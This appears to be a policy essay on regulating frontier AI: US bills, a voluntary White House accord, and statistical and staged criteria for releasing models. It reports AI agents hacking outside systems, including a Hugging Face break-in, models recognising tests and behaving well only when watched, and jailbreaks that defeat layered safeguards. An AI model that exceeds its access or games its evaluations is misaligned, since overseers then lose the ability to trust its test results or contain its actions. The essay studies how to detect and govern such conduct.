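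Ball's more recent plan, *Be It Enacted* (Hyperdimensional, October 2025), has no such exchange. It would leave existing liability law in place for several years and require large developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used models would also publish how they intend those models to behave. States could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, describes these as incremental steps while the country works out what it wants from AI.

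The FRONTIER Act also uses licensed private verifiers, but makes using them compulsory for the largest developers. It protects the verifiers, rather than the developers, from lawsuits. Injured people or their families could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. A verifier could still lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which gives it a reason to be careful.

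In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models. A law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, whatever the size of its latest training run. They argued that training computation had become a poor guide to a model's abilities because developers increasingly improve models in other ways. Many risks also come from how a company operates, including its security and its internal use of models.

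The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument. A rule about releases would not have covered the agents involved, but a regulator responsible for OpenAI as a company could have inspected its test environments beforehand. But a spending threshold misses a small company that makes a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by fine-tuning open weights. Regulating companies also doesn't settle whether the regulator can stop a release or only ask questions. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act combine the two approaches by setting thresholds for both computing and money.

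### Prospects in Congress

None of the federal bills has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the rest of the June draft passed the House Science Committee that month, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. At the time, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

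Those plans changed when Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

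A strong law would still need Republican votes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, the Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks there may be enough votes for narrower measures such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches. A power to block releases would be much harder to pass over the objections of a president who has vowed never to "stifle" AI.

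### The White House accord

In the meantime, the administration relies on a promise by the companies to control themselves. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

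1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has a clear advantage over laws that focus on release because its controls also apply before then. The companies promise to make sure their models do not hack into other systems, as several models did during tests in 2026. But no public body can enforce the accord, and Trump described it only as morally binding. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditors' findings or hold back a model that worries them.

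The accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Earlier promises suggest why that might be necessary. AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, but when FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep them, only some said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Companies had made progress on some of the commitments, such as red-teaming, but it was unclear whether the pledge was the reason.

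The signatories set dates for all four layers when they met officials on 3 December (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how it will set up controls to keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

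The auditors will therefore start before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls being audited. Each company could also choose standards that it already meets. Publishing the standards in January, and the auditors' main findings some months later, would let outsiders compare the six companies and give Congress something to write into law.

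## Criteria for judging whether a model is ready for release

The FRONTIER Act would require a private verifier to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk, while the White House accord lets each company choose its own standards. Whoever decides needs evidence about the model and its protections, some of which tests can provide. They also need a limit on how much risk is acceptable, and people have to choose that limit.

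Older industries state their risk limits as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. These describe what a model can do, but not how likely it is to cause harm, which also depends on who can use the model, what protections surround it and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

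### Eight criteria and their weaknesses

| Criterion | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Set the model hacking, biology and self-copying tasks, with its refusals removed and good tools | A low score may mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model |
| Strength of safeguards | Have skilled people attack them, and record how many attempts succeed and how long the first success takes | Attackers will try methods that the testers did not |
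| Marginal risk | Compare what people can do with the model and with the tools they already have | The answer depends on the baseline |
| Tendency to deceive or exceed its authority | Give the model long, realistic tasks with opportunities to misbehave, and count how often it takes them | The model may recognise the test |
| Security of the weights | Pay outside teams to try to steal them | Hired teams have less time and money than a hostile state |
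| Ability to detect misuse and withdraw access | Plant fake misuse, and record how much of it the monitors catch and how fast staff respond | Real attackers may hide better than the people planting the fakes |
| Readiness of outside defenders | Count how many serious flaws defenders have patched, and how many users have installed the patches | The developer does not control the people who do this work |
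| Independent checking | Record how much time and access evaluators had, and whether they could publish | Good access does not guarantee good tests |

Capability tests should come first, because their results determine how demanding the other criteria need to be. A model that cannot help with any serious attack needs little more than ordinary product testing. For a dangerous model, averaging the eight results would be a mistake, because excellent filters don't make up for poor security. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

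OpenAI has set measurable targets for detecting and stopping misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A stop command halts a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Chinese news site IT Home (2026). The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

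These targets apply to OpenAI's own training and testing, but a regulator could set similar ones for customers' use. Meeting them would be a large improvement on OpenAI's response in July 2026, when it took days to discover its agents' probable role in the Hugging Face break-in. Still, an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, and the time is counted only from when the monitor notices something.

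Defenders' readiness is harder to turn into a condition for release. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's November count, so a rule that required 90% could let a few overworked volunteers delay a model for years. It would be more practical to track serious flaws in a fixed list of widely used software and set a date after which the developer no longer has to wait.

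### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year with existing tools and would carry out 103 if a new model were public. The absolute risk is 103 attacks, and the model's marginal risk is three. Only those three are a reason to withhold the model, because the other 100 will happen anyway.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. It is also easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to quantify it. Analysts choose a scenario, such as a certain kind of attack, and use historical rates, incident reports and expert review to estimate each probability in it for a world without language models. They then repeat the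 estimates with language models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. The method works less well for loss of control over a model, which could not happen without the model and so has no baseline.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

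The choice of baseline can completely change the estimate of a model's marginal risk. Williams and colleagues list four that developers could use: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose there were 60 attacks a year before modern AI, existing models raised that to 100, and the new model raises it to 103. The new total is 43 above the pre-AI level but only three above the current one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

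Comparison with competitors is the most controversial criterion. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to it in some way, according to Williams and colleagues. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to competitors only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. A year later, the policy required only that another developer be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, although Anthropic would then also call for regulation.

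Meta, by contrast, rates a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threats, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical, because each threat could still be carried out with the other.

A company can responsibly relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it establishes that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model had passed a threshold, and it would know much less about a competitor's model. Companies also keep some protections secret, so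 a competitor may underestimate them.

Even an accurate comparison can mislead when the danger is accidents, because each poorly protected model adds its own. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, makes a related objection using a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. If ten such laboratories exist and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a pandemic in a given month is

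1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

An eleventh laboratory raises the risk to about 10.5%, adding 0.9 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only laboratory. The objection is right that other people's carelessness is no excuse, but calculating marginal risk correctly leads to the same conclusion.

### How total risk can rise without limit

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the expected number of serious attacks by no more than 5% over the level after the previous release. Every model can pass while the total keeps growing, to as much as 2.7 times its original level after 20 releases and 11.5 times after 50. An absolute limit slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If each release may add three attacks a year, 50 releases can add 150 a year.

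Williams and colleagues call this gradual version a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company releases a poorly protected model and several others relax their safeguards at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that counting competitors' expected future models would make this worse, because each company could then act recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

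Other industries are stricter. Some European transport rules require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so small increases in danger can't accumulate from one design to the next. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

One remedy is to cap the total risk. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget", which limits how much risk each part of an AI system may contribute. Regulators could apply the same idea to all public models together. If the budget allowed 50 attacks a year above the pre-AI level of 60, existing models would already have used 40, and the new model would use three of the remaining ten.

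Once the budget ran out, however, blocking the next model would prevent only the attacks that model would add. To reduce the total number of attacks, developers would have to strengthen the safeguards on models already in use, or defenders would have to improve. A budget would also favour companies that released dangerous models early, unless regulators could make them give back some of their share.

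A regulator needs two baselines. Comparing a model with those already available shows how much harm withholding it would prevent. To see whether developers have together added too much risk, the regulator also needs to compare the total risk from AI with its level in a fixed year, such as 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that companies say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

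Testing can also weaken if its intensity depends on how a model compares with the best existing ones. Tse and colleagues would test open-weight models most intensively if they surpass the best closed models, use standard tests if they match them, and require only light checks if they are well behind. This saves effort, but as the best models improve, a model with the same dangerous abilities would get lighter checks over time. To prevent this, regulators could keep a fixed list of abilities that always require full testing.

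### What a clean test proves

Imagine that testers make 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

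The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show it.

| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million attempts |
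|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A manufacturer would have to fly a new aircraft for about three billion hours to demonstrate aviation's one-in-a-billion standard through flight tests alone. Engineers instead test the parts and analyse how failures could combine. AI developers understand the inside of their models much less well, so they rely more on testing the whole system, even though it would take an impractical number of tests to show that a failure is very rare.

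The attempts may also be less independent than they look. If testers try 30 methods in ten wordings each, and every wording of a method gives the same result, they have made only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

Even a correctly calculated upper bound on the failure rate is unreliable when attackers adapt, because it applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the prompts testers might write gets past the safeguards. A test that samples 300 of those prompts has a 99.7% chance of missing the problem. An attacker can keep changing the prompts that come closest to working until one succeeds, and then post it online. If 10,000 people copy it, the failure rate among them may be close to 100%, although the model has not changed.

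The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is more informative than the share of attempts that fail. If ten skilled teams each spend 100 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, casual users probably won't find one quickly. This doesn't show that the safeguards will hold for a year, so the developer has to keep testing after release.

A safety margin can cover some of what the tests miss. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one in case testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, the model is later improved, or attackers get around its safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers often leave it out. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that engineers may make the fasteners on critical structures at least four times stronger than necessary. An AI developer could similarly introduce its strictest safeguards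 when a model can complete half the steps of a dangerous attack, rather than waiting until it can complete them all.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it can pass any number of tests. If it recognises nine in ten test situations, only 30 of 300 clean attempts are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is 9.5%. If it recognises every test, the result sets no limit on how it behaves elsewhere.

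Testers usually can't tell in which attempts a model suspected it was being tested, so they don't know which to discount. A model may write the suspicion in its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra often did, but it may also leave it out. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits above which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would be useful, but a developer could meet the limit by training its model not to mention its suspicions, which would make the tests look more reliable than they are.

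More realistic tests should help developers judge whether a model is ready for release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole tasks and restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It concludes that tests should match the variety and length of the work people give a model.

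This is good evidence for a small first stage. But OpenAI could build the tests only after the model had misbehaved on real systems, so the method is unsuitable for harms that would be unacceptable even once.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that short tests also cannot capture the cumulative effect of AI help over a long period. Someone who asks for one harmless-looking piece of a weapons project each week might pass every individual check.

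### Tests that are too short for the best models

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times human experts on each task, then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take the experts longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

By May 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure an early version of Claude Mythos Preview precisely. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

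Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model completed three of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks would be about 15% to 95%. The method of analysis also matters more when there are few hard tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' less.

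A model's time horizon is relevant to release because the most serious attacks and research projects take people weeks, though it does not measure danger. A rule that required stricter safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours could not be applied reliably with METR's current tasks. Building a better test would be expensive, since timing one expert on each of 100 tasks of that length would take 4,000 hours of work. Until a better test exists, a regulator should treat a result of "at least 16 hours" as if the model had reached the 40-hour threshold, so that developers do not benefit from the lack of good tests.

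### Testing with safeguards on and off

Tests with the safeguards off show what a jailbreak or a theft of the weights would expose. Two invented models illustrate why a regulator needs those results as well as the ones with safeguards on:

| | Attacks completed with safeguards off | Attacks completed with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.6% |
| Model B | 1% | 0.6% |

With safeguards on, Models A and B look equally safe. But Model A would become extremely dangerous if somebody found a universal jailbreak or stole its weights, whereas Model B would be hardly more dangerous than before. A developer could offer Model A through its own servers if it had good security and monitoring, but should not publish the weights.

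Testers also need to attack all the safeguards together, because testing each one separately would not show whether the same attacks defeat them all. Suppose that a model's refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get through. But if the same trick, such as writing in code, defeats all three, up to 10% may get through.

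### Safety cases

No single test can show that a model is ready, so somebody has to explain how the different pieces of evidence fit together. A safety case provides this explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did.

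A safety case starts with a specific claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For example, a developer might claim that giving 1,000 vetted organisations a strong hacking model for a month would not substantially increase the risk of a major cyberattack. The argument could rest on four claims:

1. The organisations are who they say they are. The evidence is the results of identity checks.
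2. The safeguards would stop most attacks by a dishonest employee or an account thief. The evidence is red-teaming of the final version.
3. Staff would notice and stop the rest within an hour. The evidence is a trial with planted misuse.
4. Nobody is likely to steal the weights. The evidence is attempted thefts by hired teams.

A reviewer can then look for the weakest part. If the only evidence for the third claim were that nobody had reported misuse, that would be weak evidence that the monitors work. The reviewer should also ask how much depends on every claim being true. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%.

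In its September 2026 guidelines, as reported by The Indian Express, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines organised the evidence around how well training had aligned the model, whether its environment would contain it, and whether monitors would catch misbehaviour. They covered only training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and not later use by staff or customers.

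By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to staff use and from there to outside users. OpenAI still both makes and judges the safety cases, so the process would be more convincing if independent evaluators could challenge each one before the company acted on it.

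*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* questions whether safety cases suit AI at all. Engineers designed them for mature technologies, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a danger nobody has thought of, and a well-organised document may make people feel safer than they should. These limits are a good reason not to accept a safety case as proof that the chance of a catastrophe is below, say, one in a million, since present tests can't support such figures. They are a weaker objection to using one to justify a small preview that the developer can end at any time, because a mistake would do much less harm.

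### A rule for widening access

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds for AI models. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building models beyond each threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether the developer can monitor the model reliably. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

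This would place the first decision before a model exists, which makes sense after the incidents of 2026. But perplexity is a poor basis for a common rule. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI also did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

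The table sets out a possible rule for the whole process, starting with training, and uses example numbers. The rule divides outside release into three stages, each harder to reverse than the one before.

| Stage | What the developer must show (measurement) | What somebody must decide (judgement) | What triggers withdrawal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing in a sealed environment | Hired teams and the developer's best models fail to break out; a stop command works within a minute | Whether the new abilities are worth the risk of creating them | Any contact with outside systems, or a failure of monitoring | The developer, with safety staff able to halt work |
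| Use by the developer's staff | Serious misbehaviour in long, realistic tasks stays below a set rate; monitors catch 95% of planted cases | Which systems the model may reach, and what rate is acceptable | A serious unauthorised action, especially one the monitors missed | The developer, after outside evaluators see the evidence |
| Limited preview | Evaluators have tested the final version with safeguards on and off; hired teams have failed to steal the weights | Who gets access first, and whether the added risk is acceptable | A universal jailbreak, a theft of weights or misuse by a partner | The developer, after evaluators publish their findings |
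| Public access on the developer's servers | No known universal jailbreak remains open; staff stop planted misuse within an hour; defenders have patched a set share of serious flaws or had a set time to do so | Whether the marginal and total risks are both acceptable | Safeguards fail in a way that exposes abilities not available elsewhere | The developer; for catastrophic risks, a public body can block the release within a deadline |
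| Published weights | Evaluators have removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and measured what the model can then do | Whether the risk is acceptable with no safeguards and no way back | None, because withdrawal is impossible | A public body for models with catastrophic abilities; otherwise the developer |

Measurements can show whether a model meets a standard, but someone has to judge where to set the standard. Whether monitors should have to catch 95% of planted misuse, for example, depends on how much harm the other 5% could do. Gipiškis and colleagues say the hardest step is deciding what risk is acceptable, because it combines moral and technical judgement. They argue that, under the EU AI Act, the moral part should reflect what society finds acceptable, not only the views of a company's safety team or managers. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers,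 sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A public body could do the same for AI, preferably before anyone knows which company's model will be the first to fail.

The standards also have to allow for chance in test results. A monitor that catches 96 out of 100 planted cases appears to meet the 95% requirement, but its true rate could be as low as 90%. If it catches 59 out of 59 planted cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%, provided the cases are independent and resemble real misuse.

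A developer should not move a model to the next stage just because a set amount of time has passed. Before a preview, the developer should say which faults the preview is large enough to find. If the preview ends with too few user-days to find them, the developer can extend it, add users or admit that it still doesn't know whether the model has those faults.

Withdrawing access should require less evidence than widening it, because a mistaken pause on a hosted model is usually easier to undo than a serious attack. But the developer should restrict only the uses that are dangerous. If a jailbreak works only for hacking, for example, other uses of the model should continue. The developer should act immediately on a trigger and report it to the evaluators within a day. Before restoring access, it should test the repaired version against the successful attack and variations on it.

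A substantially improved model should go back to an earlier stage even if it keeps its name, as the stronger version of Mythos Preview did. Evaluators could repeat only the tests that the change might affect, so testing a small update might take days. An update that gives a model much more autonomy or a new set of tools should start again with the developer's own staff, even if millions of people already use the previous version.
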